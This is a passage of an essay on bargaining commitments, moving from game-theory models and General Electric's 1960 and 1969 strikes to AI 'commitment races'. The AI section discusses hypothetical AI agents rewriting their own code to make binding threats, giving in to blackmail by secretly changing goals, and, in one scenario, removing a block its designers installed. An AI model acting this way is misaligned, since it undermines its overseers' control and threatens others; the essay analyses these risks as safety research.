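| A tries to commit | 85, 15 | 25.5, 25.5 |

If both try, there is a 21 per cent chance that only A succeeds and gets 100 points, and a 9 per cent chance that both fail and he gets 50, so he averages 25.5 points. If only B tries, A gets 50 points when B fails and nothing when B succeeds, for an average of 15. A should therefore try if B does. He should also try if B does not, because he then averages 85 points by trying and gets 50 by abstaining. The same is true for B. Both therefore try, and because they have a 49 per cent chance of reaching an impasse, they lose on average about half of what they could have shared.

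Unlike escalating in Chicken, trying to commit is better here whatever the other side does, although both would prefer a world in which neither could try. They would also prefer commitments to be less reliable:

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance of impasse | Average for each side if both try | Average for a side that alone abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 49.5 | 45 |
| 30% | 9% | 45.5 | 35 |
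| 50% | 25% | 37.5 | 25 |
| 70% | 49% | 25.5 | 15 |
| 90% | 81% | 9.5 | 5 |

If commitments never fail, a side that expects the other to commit gets nothing either way, so even a tiny cost is a reason not to try to commit. Ellingsen and Miettinen found three possible outcomes in that case. One side takes everything in two of them, and conflict is very likely in the third. For example, if trying to commit costs 1 point, each side might try 98 per cent of the time, which would lead to an impasse 96 per cent of the time.

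### What hearing first would change

The two sides lose so much because each tries to commit without knowing whether the other has succeeded. Suppose instead that A tries first and B learns the result. If A has succeeded, B gives in, and if A has failed, B makes his own attempt, so there is never an impasse. B still expects 25.5 points, but A now expects 74.5. A gains all of the 49 points that the two sides would have lost on average to impasse.

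B therefore loses nothing by listening, and he gains if A's demand leaves him even one point. Shutting his inbound channel would not help him, because A would try to commit anyway. Schelling's seller held back only because she was sure the absent buyer would bind himself. B's attempt, however, has a 30 per cent chance of failing, which is enough to make it worthwhile for A to try.

B can deter A from trying to commit himself only if B is out of reach and very likely to succeed in his own commitment. If A loses 2 points by trying, he refrains only when B's chance of success is above about 94 per cent. A bargainer whose commitment is unreliable may therefore make himself unreachable, as Schelling recommends, and still face a committed opponent.

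### Assumptions that matter

The model leaves the bargainers no chance to react to each other once they have tried to commit. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* notes that it may be unavoidable for both sides to try if they can do so only before negotiations begin and may not succeed. In real talks they can often try again, or let a commitment lapse. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, added both possibilities. Their bargainers still begin by committing to incompatible offers, but each commitment has some chance of lapsing, and the two sides agree once one commitment lapses. The impasse becomes a war of attrition, in which both sides lose time instead of the whole gain from a deal. The eventual terms are more equal when commitments lapse more quickly.

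The delay depends heavily on how durable the commitments are. If each side has a one in five chance of giving way in any week, the first concession will come after just under three weeks on average. If the chance is one in 25, the average rises to nearly 13 weeks.

The result also depends on treating the chance of success as fixed. In Crawford's model, that chance depends on whether a bargainer would rather accept the penalty for backing down than hold out. Later theorists found that the two sides may always agree if they face the same uncertain penalty, which can take any value in a range, and each receives slightly different evidence about it. In 1996, Abhinay Muthoo assumed that both sides know the penalties and that larger concessions bring larger ones. Each can then work out how much the other will concede, so they settle, and the side that finds it harder to make concessions gets the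 larger share.

Weak commitments do little damage. Tatur, in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, studied attempts that leave considerable doubt about whether a bargainer will be bound. As both sides' power to commit shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches the generalized Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for dividing gains according to each side's bargaining power and what it would get without a deal. Likewise, in the simpler model, when attempts succeed 10 per cent of the time, each side expects 49.5 points, almost the same as if neither could commit.

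With more than two parties, the effect of commitments depends on the voting rule. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, players can declare that they will reject any proposal that gives them less than some minimum. There is always an equilibrium in which they waste part of the gain if an agreement needs everyone's consent, but none if a majority is enough, presumably because the others can leave out anyone who demands too much.

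Real people also seem less greedy than these models assume. Chlass and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, let responders in an ultimatum game commit before the proposer made an offer. When only the responder could commit, he had the same incentives as an ordinary proposer, yet responders made less aggressive demands than proposers did. In the simple model, if A could rely on B to demand only 70, A would stay flexible, because he would expect 36 points from doing so and 31.8 from trying to take everything. But a selfish B who expects A to stay flexible has no reason to stop at 70.

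### General Electric's "fair, firm offer"

GE made a demand that it considered moderate and then tried to make it impossible to change. According to *National Labor Relations Board, Petitioner, v. General Electric Company, Respondent* (1969), a ruling by the Second Circuit federal appeals court, this policy grew out of a serious strike in 1946. GE gave in and later described the settlement as a "debacle". Lemuel Boulware, a GE vice president, then proposed a new way of dealing with employees, which became known as Boulwarism.

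GE began by asking its local managers what employees wanted and expected. It worked out what various proposals would cost and put together a complete package it thought was attractive and affordable. Then it advertised the package to employees and the public as a "fair, firm offer", much as it advertised its refrigerators. The company said it was holding nothing back. It would change the offer if the union pointed out facts it had missed, but not just because the union disagreed or went on strike.

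GE saw ordinary wage bargaining as a ritual in which both sides opened with absurd figures and ended up where they had always expected to. It also thought the ritual let the union take credit for money the company had been willing to pay all along.

GE was more careful than the house buyer who commits himself to a price lower than the seller can accept. It investigated what its employees would settle for before it committed itself. After that, it tried to listen to facts while ignoring demands and threats, rather than cutting off communication altogether.

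Publicity made the offer hard to change. Schelling pointed out in 1956 that a bargainer can use his reputation as a commitment only if others can see both his opening offer and the final result. He added that a bargainer benefits from having many other negotiations that a concession would affect, because he then has the excuse that he would have to do the same for everyone else. GE had both. It dealt with more than 100 unions and bargaining agents, offered all of them substantially the same terms, and assured employees without a union that they would get no less. In 1960 it had about 250,000 employees, and the largest union, the International Union of Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers (IUE), represented some 70,000 of them. Extending a concession won by the IUE to all employees would have cost GE about three and a half times as much as giving it to IUE members alone.

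### The strike of 1960

The IUE presented its proposals in June 1960, and GE's chief negotiator, Philip Moore, called their cost "astronomical". GE made its offer on 29 August. The union asked the company to delay publicizing the offer until union negotiators had studied it and suggested changes, so that GE could still revise it. GE released the offer the next day. Schelling had suggested that two sides who both fear a stalemate might agree to keep their offers secret, but only the union wanted this. By the end of October, a typical employee at some of the larger plants had received over 100 written messages from the company.

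The union had trouble finding the new facts that might have changed GE's mind, because the company would not give it the figures. When union negotiators asked what a proposal would cost, GE said it discussed the level of benefits, not costs. When they asked how many employees would have benefited from one part of the offer, Moore replied, "Somewhere between zero and 100 per cent." The union was hardly more flexible, since it refused to rank its demands and called them all "musts".

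On 28 September, four days before the strike, a union negotiator proposed moving some of the money GE had already offered into unemployment benefits, at no extra cost to the company. Moore answered that "we would look ridiculous to change it at this late date". GE had told employees before their strike vote that this was the offer, and its publicity had made even a change that cost nothing look like a defeat.

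The IUE went on strike on 2 October. GE offered some union locals the old contract's terms, minus the cost-of-living increases, if they stayed at work. At first these terms were better than those GE had offered the national negotiators. GE was looking for people who might settle on the union's behalf, and every local that went back to work would have weakened the union's commitment to the strike. On 22 October, the union signed a short memorandum accepting GE's terms without seeing the full contract, and the strike ended two days later.

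In the models' terms, both sides tried to commit themselves, and the union gave up its commitment first. GE had some reason to expect this, because the union had failed to raise enough support for a strike in 1958. GE also employed many managers and supervisors who could fill in during a strike, so waiting may have cost it less.

### What good faith requires

American law limits how a company may commit itself in wage talks. Under the National Labor Relations Act, an employer and the union that represents its workers must meet at reasonable times and bargain in good faith over wages, hours and working conditions. But Congress added in 1947 that neither side has to agree to a proposal or make a concession. GE was therefore free to refuse every demand the union made. The dispute was about whether GE could deliberately make itself unable to accept any of them.

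The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, ruled against GE in December 1964. In *General Electric Company*, the board held that GE had failed to provide information in time, tried to deal separately with locals, and presented an accident insurance plan on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. It also held that the company's whole approach to the talks showed a lack of good faith.

The Second Circuit upheld the board's order in October 1969, by two votes to one. Judge Irving Kaufman wrote that an employer may make his best offer first, advertise it and refuse to haggle. But he may not combine take-it-or-leave-it bargaining with a public show of firmness so strong that he is "himself unable to alter a position once taken". By publicizing its firmness, GE had made itself unable to back down.

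Kaufman compared GE to an employer who goes on a long vacation after telling his negotiator not to budge. He saw no difference between that employer and one who stays at work and repeats the order every day. The vacationing employer is using almost exactly Schelling's tactic of sending an agent with fixed instructions. A house buyer may use this tactic, but under this ruling an employer cannot use it to escape the duty to bargain, because he arranged his own absence.

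The duty to provide information limits a different kind of commitment, an employer's claim that he cannot pay more. In 1956, the Supreme Court considered a company that said a wage rise of more than 2½ cents an hour would put it out of business, but refused to show the union its finances. The Court held that a claim important enough to make in bargaining needs some proof. An employer can still refuse to pay more, but if he says he is unable to, the union can ask for evidence.

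In the simple model, such rules might help both sides. If the law reduced each side's chance of committing itself from 70 to 30 per cent, the chance of an impasse would fall from 49 to 9 per cent, and each side would expect 45.5 points instead of 25.5. But if the law reduced only one side's chance, that side would expect 19.5 points and the other 59.5. The unions at GE kept their right to strike and could still rally their members, so the effect depends largely on whether the board and the courts would treat a union's public promises as they treated GE's.

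The law also protected the union's commitments by barring GE from making separate deals with locals, since such deals can undermine a union's negotiators even if they hold firm. The Second Circuit did allow GE to tell a local what it had offered nationally, as long as it was not seeking a separate settlement. Because the ban made it easier for the union to stand by its demands, the duty to bargain may make some impasses more likely, though it makes others less likely.

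### GE's case

Judge Henry Friendly gave the fullest defence of the company in his dissent. He agreed that GE had broken the law by withholding cost figures and by bargaining with locals, but he rejected the finding of overall bad faith. The board's lawyer had conceded that GE wanted an agreement, and nobody had challenged the fairness of its offer. If the law lets a company listen to a union's arguments and then refuse to move because it is confident of its strength, Friendly saw no reason why the company should not tell its employees so.

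Friendly's best argument was that unions bind themselves in the same way. A union that has won a good contract from one employer may announce that it will take no less from others, and it is then as unable to retreat as GE was. Nobody had thought this illegal. The majority replied that it condemned only a particular combination of publicity and bargaining tactics, but Friendly thought that neither GE nor anyone else could tell from the ruling how much of each was allowed.

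Friendly also doubted that GE had lost the ability to change its offer, since it had done so several times. It let the union choose to reopen wage talks in 1962 instead of taking an automatic 4 per cent rise, and it offered extra holidays in exchange for part of that rise. It also reduced what union representatives had to pay towards their pensions, and removed a restriction in the insurance plan that employees particularly disliked. The majority considered most of these changes minor or mere corrections. Friendly replied that the union's negotiators had welcomed some of them at the time, calling one "an excellent proposition".

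Friendly thought the majority had taken Moore's remark about looking ridiculous out of context. GE had opposed that kind of unemployment benefit since 1958, mainly on principle, and Moore had gone on to invite the union to persuade him if it had anything new. Friendly also relied on a law that protects employers' expressions of opinion unless they contain a threat or the promise of a benefit. He thought the company's most important argument against a strike was that workers would gain nothing from it.

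*Boulwareism and Good Faith Collective Bargaining*, a contemporary law-review article, observed that Boulwarism seemed capable, on its face, of reaching the same results as ordinary bargaining more efficiently. If GE's first offer was roughly where haggling would have ended, both sides could avoid weeks of posturing. But GE chose the figure, and the union could not check whether it was fair without the cost studies that the company kept to itself.

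GE's refusal to share its figures is the weakest part of its case. A company that promises to change its offer only in response to new facts needs to help the union find them. Friendly's examples show that GE could still make changes, but the refusal made them much harder to win. GE might have had a better claim to an open mind if it had published its calculations with its offer.

### The strike of 1969–70

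By the time the Second Circuit ruled, GE and the IUE had negotiated two more contracts and the unions had called another strike, so the board's order could do little about what had happened in 1960.

The unions had meanwhile found a way to make their own position more durable. GE dealt with more than 80 unions in 1966, according to VanHofwegen's *General Electric Co. v. National Labor Relations Board*, and the IUE formed a joint committee with seven of them. In an earlier case, the Second Circuit (1969) considered GE's walkout from a meeting with this committee. GE had refused to listen because it objected to the presence of other unions' representatives. The court's June 1969 decision strengthened the IUE's position considerably, as Friendly, who had joined the decision, acknowledged in his dissent four months later.

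GE again announced that its whole offer was on the table. Asked whether the offer was final, a spokesman replied, "Not necessarily, but it is all that should be there at this time." This left a little more room for change than the company's language in 1960 had. The unions were determined to end the practice. TIME's *Labor's Opening Fight for Higher Wages* described the strike as a fight over ideology as much as money.

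The strike lasted 102 days, compared with about three weeks in 1960. The United Electrical Workers (UE), a smaller union at GE, puts the number of strikers at over 150,000. UE's *The History of the CBC* describes members of different unions sitting at each other's bargaining tables and joining each other's picket lines. This made it harder for GE to isolate one union and wait for it to give in. The longer strike fits the war-of-attrition model, in which a strike lasts longer when neither side's commitment lapses quickly, but the two strikes were nine years apart and differed in many other ways.

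UE says that the strike defeated Boulwarism and won higher wages and cost-of-living increases. Reports from the time were more mixed. According to Fifth Estate, a radical newspaper in Detroit, UE's president called the agreement the first negotiated settlement with GE in 20 years, while the *Wall Street Journal* said it contained enough concessions for both sides to claim victory. Union members in Syracuse, Schenectady and several other places voted against it. Even so, GE had changed a publicly announced offer after a long strike, and its employees would remember that the next time it called an offer firm.

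## AI agents that race to commit before they learn about each other

General Electric's publicity made its wage offers hard, but not impossible, to change. A computer program might bind itself far more tightly by rewriting its own code to carry out a threat whatever happens. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that advanced AI agents could therefore be drawn into a race to bind themselves before learning what the others had done. They would have to choose their commitments while they still knew little about the world or each other.

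Kokotajlo published the argument on a forum for AI researchers and introduced it as strong claims that he held weakly. A year later he added that he thought it was one of the most important things to think about. The argument isn't based on an experiment, so its strength depends on whether future agents would have the motives he describes.

### Bullies and cowards

The argument concerns agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. Kokotajlo calls them consequentialists, in a narrower sense than usual, because they ignore how their options came about. If an opponent has deliberately removed every good option, such an agent picks the best of those that remain. Kokotajlo calls it a coward because it gives in to credible threats whenever resisting would be worse. It is also a bully because it threatens anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. In the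 demand game, A is a bully when he demands 99 points, and B is a coward when he accepts the remaining one.

Committing to an aggressive demand benefits an agent only if enough of its possible opponents would give in. Suppose an agent can get 50 points out of 100 by compromising. If it instead commits to demanding 80, it gets 80 from an opponent that gives in and nothing from one that refuses. Committing is then better on average if more than 62.5 per cent of the opponents it might meet would give in.

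Even a coward may resist to protect its reputation, since a child who hands over his lunch money today can expect to lose it again tomorrow. Kokotajlo accepts that this is enough to prevent most bullying in ordinary life, but he thinks it may fail when the stakes are very high or when nobody else will hear what happened. Repetition can also help the player who makes the threats. Kokotajlo points to the folk theorem, which implies that when the same players repeat a game indefinitely, almost any division can be stable if each expects the other to punish departures from it. For example, if both players start out expecting A to punish anything other than 80 for himself and 20 for B, A can get 80 every time.

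An agent that understands this has a reason to commit quickly. As in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, each agent may do better to commit whatever the other does, even though the pair would do best if both held back. Here, holding back means studying the situation first, so agents that rush commit before they understand it. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns and the prize grows with every turn, but each wants to be the one who ends the game and takes the larger share.

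### Learning first and acting first

In a commitment race, who is "first" depends on the order in which the agents learn about each other, not on clock time. An agent gives way to the commitments it knows about when it makes its own choice, no matter when the other side made them.

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) uses a version of Chicken in which the player who acts second has the advantage of committing first. One driver can perfectly predict how the other, Alice, will respond to anything he does. He either swerves or keeps going, and Alice sees his choice before making hers. She gets 0 if she keeps going and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he keeps going, and −10 if they crash.

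The predictor acts before Alice but foresees how she will respond. If she would swerve on seeing him keep going, he keeps going and she gets −1. If she would keep going no matter what she saw, he swerves and she gets 0. In the second case, her policy comes before his choice in the order that matters, because he knows her policy when he chooses and his choice cannot change it.

The predictor worked out Alice's policy without receiving anything from her, and this affected him just as a letter announcing it would have. Something similar happens between people. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's follower, for example, gives way to a commitment that she has inferred but not seen. An AI agent might be able to do much more, perhaps by running a copy of its opponent's program to see what it does. Such an agent can learn about its opponent by thinking about it, even when communication between them is cut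 off.

The 2025 forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people) gives a lurid example. A peaceful civilization simulates ways its history might have gone and, in one simulation, finds an AI that wants only to make paperclips. The AI foresaw that somebody might simulate it, so it bound itself to torture, in simulations of its own, anyone who does so and then fails to make paperclips. The civilization checks the AI's code, sees that the threat is real and starts making paperclips. The AI would have had nothing to gain from the threat if the civilization had never run the simulation or had bound itself beforehand to ignore such threats.

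The AI in this story can influence the civilization only because the simulation is accurate. If the civilization had merely imagined a cruel AI, its fears would not have depended on what any real AI decided, so no real AI could have gained by deciding to be cruel. More generally, an agent can influence an opponent in this way only to the extent that the opponent's picture of the agent depends on what the agent is actually like.

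Kokotajlo worries most about cases in which agents can interact only by predicting each other. Some researchers think that agents too far apart to exchange messages might still bargain by reasoning about each other, which they call acausal trade. Kokotajlo argues that an agent couldn't bluff in such a trade, because the others would see its reasoning as well as its conclusion. He also argues that it would be under constant pressure to commit before thinking further. Nobody knows whether acausal trade will ever happen, and Kokotajlo says that much of his concern applies only if it is real.

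One reader of Kokotajlo's post objected that a commitment is useless if the other side never learns of it, so a driver in Chicken can wear a blindfold to defeat an opponent who throws away his steering wheel. If both drivers wear one, neither has any reason to throw the wheel away. Kokotajlo replied that the other driver can still see the one wearing the blindfold, who has in effect committed himself to act on whatever he believed before putting it on. Two blindfolded drivers also still have to decide whether to swerve, and if each expects the other to, they crash.

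### Two ideas of what is fair

Kokotajlo gives an example of a race that ends in disaster even though neither agent sets out to exploit anyone. Two AI agents think briefly about game theory, see that bullies do well against cowards, and rewrite themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. But one defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other defines it using a different formula, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they are locked into a war.

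Kokotajlo gives no figures, but a simple example shows how two reasonable rules can lead to different outcomes. Suppose agents A and B have 100 hours of computing time to share. A could use all of it, while B has work for only 50 hours. Each agent values all the hours it can use equally, and neither gets any unless they agree. With A's hours first, the possible outcomes fill a quadrilateral with corners at (0, 0), (0, 50), (50, 50) and (100, 0).

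The Nash solution is the outcome that maximizes the product of the two gains. Here it is 50 hours each, which gives a product of 2,500, while a split of 60 and 40 gives only 2,400. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could get. A could get at most 100 hours and B at most 50, so A gets twice as much as B. That is about 67 hours for A and 33 for B, two-thirds of each side's maximum.

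Both rules can be defended. If B could use all 100 hours, the two sides would be in identical positions, and either rule would give them 50 each. An argument for the Nash solution is that B's limit rules out only divisions that nobody was going to choose, so it shouldn't change the result. An argument for the other rule is that B now needs less, and that 50 hours would satisfy B completely while leaving A with half of what it could use.

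What happens when they meet depends on which rule each has bound itself to:

| | B insists on its Nash share (50) | B insists on its Kalai-Smorodinsky share (33) |
|---|---|---|
| A insists on its Nash share (50) | They agree | They agree, with 17 hours to spare |
| A insists on its Kalai-Smorodinsky share (67) | Impasse: they want 117 hours | They agree |

The agents would reach an impasse one time in four if each picked its rule by tossing a coin, and every time if each picked the rule that favoured it. Kokotajlo's agents committed long before they met, when they could hardly have known which rule would suit them, so coin tosses may be the closer comparison. Even so, the two lose everything over a disagreement about 17 hours, because each promised a punishment far out of proportion to the offence. If they had met before committing, they would probably have split the difference.

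### Would capable agents be so hasty?

Kokotajlo argues that agents clever enough to be dangerous could still end up with this outcome, because the incentive to commit early acts on them while they are still young and comparatively ignorant. An agent also has a reason to learn more before doing anything drastic, and it will weigh that against the incentive to commit. But the wish to influence others pushes it to commit sooner than would be best for everyone, and becoming clever enough to see the problem later does not help if it can no longer change its mind.

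People seldom destroy each other over incompatible demands, though they do fight ruinous wars, especially where no authority stands over them. Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AI agents might do worse. Few people can bind themselves for life just by deciding to. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, used to tell her parents that she would hold her breath until they gave her candy, which was harmless because she couldn't have kept it up. A program, however, may only have to alter its code to bind itself, and others may be able to inspect the code and confirm that the commitment is binding. Some AI agents might also be hard to retaliate against, or have too few equals for reputation to matter much.

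Kidnapping is a partial analogy for threats between AI agents. In a later discussion, Kokotajlo remarked that most people would probably pay to free someone they love, but that governments suppress kidnapping enough that it is not a major problem in most countries. This agrees with Jenkins's conclusion that arrests do more to reduce kidnapping than refusing to pay does. If the same is true for AI agents, their safety may depend less on how each responds to threats than on whether an authority can catch and restrain those who make them, and agents that cannot reach each other would have no such authority.

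Another reader of the post doubted that commitment races matter much except between agents of similar strength, or where destroying is much easier than building. The reader argued that a threat's influence is limited by the harm the threatener could do, and that an agent powerful enough to do great harm could usually just take what it wanted. Kokotajlo largely agreed about power, but replied that agents might still risk committing early, whether or not it served them well.

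He has also become more hopeful about the kind of agent likely to take part in commitment races. He argues that a pure consequentialist that knew about these races would want to stop being one, and that neither people nor AI systems start out as pure consequentialists unless somebody builds them that way. People have inherited and learned many defences against exploitation, such as pride and a sense of fairness, and an AI trained on human behaviour may pick up some of them. Each opponent with such defences makes bullying less attractive. In the earlier example, the bully needs 62.5 per cent of opponents to give in, so it would do better to compromise if half of them refused.

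These claims rest on argument, and the only observation in the discussion came from a reader who had seen groups of people, all trying hard to be rational, end up punishing each other because they followed slightly different principles. Economic models of double commitment give the argument some support by showing that both sides can rationally run a large risk of impasse, but they assume the motives in doubt here. Bargaining tests can measure how often current AI systems give way, but these systems cannot rewrite themselves, so the results are an imperfect guide to systems that can.

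### Avoiding thought about hostile minds

If thinking about an opponent makes an agent vulnerable to threats, the agent might protect itself by thinking about something else. Kokotajlo has suggested that an agent could decide early on to keep learning about the world, and about bargaining in general, but put off thinking in detail about who might try to exploit it and how. Once it had found an approach to bargaining that it was happy with, it could commit to that approach and lift the restriction. Because the restriction covers only one subject, the agent need not be ignorant of others when it commits. Schelling's tariff negotiators, who have no authority to take notice of unrelated goods, protect themselves in a similar way.

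Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, has recommended something stricter, mainly for other reasons. He thinks the first very capable AI systems, which people would build for limited tasks, should not think about distant superintelligences at all. If an AI modeled a hostile mind accurately enough, that mind might find a way to act through the machine running the model. The AI might also come to believe that such a mind was simulating it and controlled everything it experienced. Or it might give in to blackmail, for example by secretly changing its goals because it expected a paperclip-making AI to do something terrible otherwise. And if it modeled whole alien societies, it might create beings that could suffer.

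The restriction would do little harm at first, since no known task for a limited AI requires it to think about minds in other parts of the universe. But Yudkowsky acknowledges that it would be unnatural. An intelligent system that wondered why we see no sign of aliens, for instance, would soon start thinking about such minds, so its designers would have to keep it from asking that question and from having a motive to ask it.

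*For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that the AI would eventually remove such a block. In its example, designers have built an AI to do one harmless job and given it reasonably good values. While improving itself, the AI reads a science-fiction story about a mysterious opponent who may be signalling from outside the Earth, and begins to wonder whether it can trust its apparent makers. Then it notices that its thoughts stop short whenever it tries to consider distant superintelligences. Its makers probably installed the block to protect it, but a hostile intelligence that had already compromised the AI and was posing as its makers would have wanted the same block. The AI feels obliged to rule this out, so it removes the block. Its designers have given it no other defence, so it must then work out for itself how to deal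 with distant superintelligences.

The post concludes that it would be better to give the AI sound defences against exploitation, so that it never has a reason to undo its designers' work. But it acknowledges that it offers only one scenario, which should not be generalized too readily, and that it has no method for building these defences. The scenario shows a weakness in exclusion, since the AI cannot check why the block is there without thinking about what it blocks, but it does not show that resistance to threats would be easier to build.

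The two suggestions also differ in how long the restriction has to last. Kokotajlo's agent avoids the subject only while it is vulnerable, and it can know the reason for the rule and agree with it. Yudkowsky's agent would have to avoid the subject for as long as it remained in use, while becoming more capable. Kokotajlo's restriction seems easier to maintain, but the boundary between safe and unsafe thinking is hard to draw. An agent can infer something about its opponents' likely behavior even from elementary game theory, and it cannot tell whether a line of thought is safe until it has partly followed it.

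Refusing to think about an opponent, like refusing to look in the Copenhagen experiment, works only if the opponent takes the refusal into account. Prediction may help here, because an opponent that can predict the agent's thoughts well enough to exploit them should also be able to predict that the agent won't have them. The danger comes from opponents that predict the agent well enough to think a threat is worthwhile, but not well enough to see that the agent won't consider it.

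### Reading the threat and refusing anyway

Updateless agents follow the policy that looked best before they received their information, even when that information favours another act. They are attractive because an agent that could read a threat without being influenced by it would not need to avoid reading it.

The usual illustration is a fair coin tossed by a wealthy and truthful predictor. If it lands heads, he asks you for $100 and gives nothing in return. If it lands tails, he pays you $1,000, provided he predicts that you would have paid the $100 on heads. Before the toss, being someone who would pay is worth $450 on average. After the coin lands heads, paying only loses you $100, so under most theories of rational choice you should keep the money unless you have already committed to paying. An updateless agent pays without a separate act of commitment, because it does what it would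 have wanted to commit to before the toss.

In the demand game, an updateless B could look at A's demand and still ask for 50, so he would not need to avoid learning it. Yudkowsky rejects the idea that a rational agent should fear information, because he thinks updatelessness keeps an agent from being harmed by what it learns.

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit described how a disposition to ignore threats can lead to disaster. Two people share an island, and one forces the other to work for him by threatening to blow it up. He is known to carry out every threat he makes. The victim frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats, and making this known. But one day the other man forgets this and threatens to blow up the island unless the victim gives him a coconut. The victim ignores him, and both die. Parfit thought it was rational for the victim to acquire the disposition,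 but irrational to act on it when doing so meant death. A defender of updatelessness would say that acquiring the disposition can't be separated from acting on it, because it would not have freed the victim if he was going to abandon it in a case like this.

Kokotajlo sees updatelessness as part of the problem, because adopting it is like making a great many commitments at once. An agent that becomes updateless will keep judging its policies by the beliefs it held at that moment, including any mistaken ones. If it already believed that an opponent had committed itself, it will give in to that opponent permanently. Kokotajlo writes that he once resolved to be updateless and is now glad that he was unable to commit to it.

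Martín Soto, who has studied updateless agents with the decision theorist Abram Demski, developed this objection in 2024. If an agent lets its action depend on what it learns about an opponent, it can avoid needless fights, but the opponent can steer it. If its action doesn't depend on what it learns, nobody can steer it, but it can't avoid those fights. The agent faces this trade-off for every piece of information. Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents don't refuse to learn things. Soto agreed, but he thinks the difficulty is that the agent must decide in advance which facts to act on, using only its original beliefs, and no rule for deciding this is right for every set of beliefs.

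In the driving example, Alice should now keep going whatever she sees, unless the other driver is too likely to be reckless and keep going no matter what her policy is. If the probability of that is *p*, always keeping going is worth −10*p* to her and being willing to swerve is worth −1, so she should be unyielding if *p* is below one in ten. Suppose that two updateless agents meet, and that each initially thought there was a 5 per cent chance that the other was reckless. Each adopted the unyielding policy because it was best given that belief, so they crash and both get −10. Neither agent made a reasoning mistake, and becoming more intelligent after adopting the policy would not save them.

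### Considerations that come up later

Macé and colleagues discuss a related failure, in which an agent commits itself before it has thought of something important. Suppose Alice has never considered that a driver might be reckless. She thinks any opponent will foresee her policy and swerve, so she resolves always to keep going. Then she sees the other driver coming straight at her and realizes that this driver might be reckless.

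A closed-minded updateless agent would stick to its plan. An open-minded one asks what probability it should have given to reckless drivers at the outset, had it thought of them, and follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. If Alice decides that she should have considered both kinds of driver equally likely, keeping going would have been worth −5 and being willing to swerve −1, so she swerves. She is still updateless in that she doesn't treat the sight of the approaching car as evidence about which kind of driver is in it.

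An opponent can exploit this. An ordinary predictor who would otherwise have swerved may keep going on purpose to make Alice think of reckless drivers and give way. She then gets −1, where a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. He has only drawn her attention to a possibility, without threatening her or telling her anything false. An agent that can be influenced by new ideas is therefore vulnerable in much the same way as one that can be influenced by demands.

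Macé and colleagues also consider a more guarded agent, which ignores the new possibility whenever taking it into account would let somebody exploit the agent. In this game the guarded agent keeps going, and crashes if the driver really is reckless. The open-minded agent always gets −1, while the closed-minded and guarded agents get at least 0 from ordinary drivers and −10 from reckless ones. The open-minded agent does better on average if more than one driver in ten is reckless. Macé and colleagues prefer the open-minded agent, and argue that the guarded one puts too much weight on not being exploited.

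The result depends on the probability that Alice assigns after the idea has occurred to her. Macé and colleagues leave open how she should choose it, but they say the principle of treating both kinds of driver as equally likely is unrealistic. Soto concludes that open-mindedness is a way to explore which partial commitments are safest, but doesn't remove the underlying trade-off. Work on open-mindedness continues, and *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a reference page that Demski edited in May 2026, describes the aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on the evidence.

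### Refusing by degrees

Yudkowsky thinks capable agents would stay out of commitment races, and he explains why with a $10 ultimatum game in which he regards $5 as fair. If someone insists on $6, he would accept with a probability slightly below five in six. The other side then gets slightly less than $5 on average, which is no better than asking for $5. If the demand is $9, he would accept with a probability slightly below five in nine. Committing earlier or more firmly doesn't help the other side, because no demand above $5 earns it more than $5 on average. He doesn't need to threaten war, and the two still make a deal most of the time.

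This would have helped the two agents with 100 hours to share. Suppose A insists on 67 hours, and B, which thinks A is entitled to 50, accepts just under three-quarters of the time. A averages about 50 hours and B about 25. On average they still waste about a quarter of the hours, compared with all of them in Kokotajlo's example.

Kokotajlo agreed that an agent worthy of being called rational would probably behave in some way like this. It would not be a consequentialist by his definition, though, because once the other player has demanded $6, accepting $4 is always better than getting nothing. He was less sure that people would build such agents, since under the standard accounts of rationality that an engineer might take from a textbook, an agent should make the best of its situation.

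Others doubted that the method would work even for ideal agents. It deters unfair demands only if opponents respond to the incentive, and an opponent might already have bound itself to insist on $6 from everyone, or to punish anyone whose idea of fairness differed from its own. It may have done so because it reasoned, just as Yudkowsky did, that its firmness would shape what others did. Yudkowsky answered that sufficiently intelligent agents would not reward attempts to outmanoeuvre them, and so would have no reason to try this on each other. Soto asked why they should all settle on that attitude, which itself seems to be a view about fairness. Yudkowsky has conceded that there is a structural problem here that he does not know how to solve, and says he was describing properties a solution would need. Soto put the chance that most superintelligences would coordinate easily, without falling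 into commitment races, below 50 per cent. Both this estimate and Yudkowsky's confidence are personal judgements.

The most optimistic proposal combines deliberate ignorance with limited punishment. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that the agents are under no real time pressure. An agent can think for as long as it likes about what to demand, provided that it does not look at the other agent's commitment first and stays simple enough for the other agent to read its commitment. Both sides should therefore blind themselves to each other's commitments, choose moderate demands, commit to them, and only then look.

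The agents' demands may overlap slightly, so the post adds a rule to stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster. Suppose two agents are dividing a pie and each has committed to demanding 51 per cent. Each takes half and destroys whatever the other has above 49 per cent. Each then cuts the other's share below 49 by half a point for every point its own share falls short of 51. At 49 per cent each is 2 points short, so both shares drop to 48. Each is then 3 points short, so the total cut grows to 1.5 points and both shares drop to 47.5. The shares settle at 47 per cent each, with only 6 per cent of the pie destroyed.

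The second round of destruction makes it risky to demand too much. Without it, an agent that demanded 70 per cent would get 70 if the other side asked for only 30, and otherwise would be cut back to the share it could have had by asking for less.

We can apply the same rule to the agents sharing 100 hours and compare it with the alternatives. The table gives the average number of hours each agent would get.

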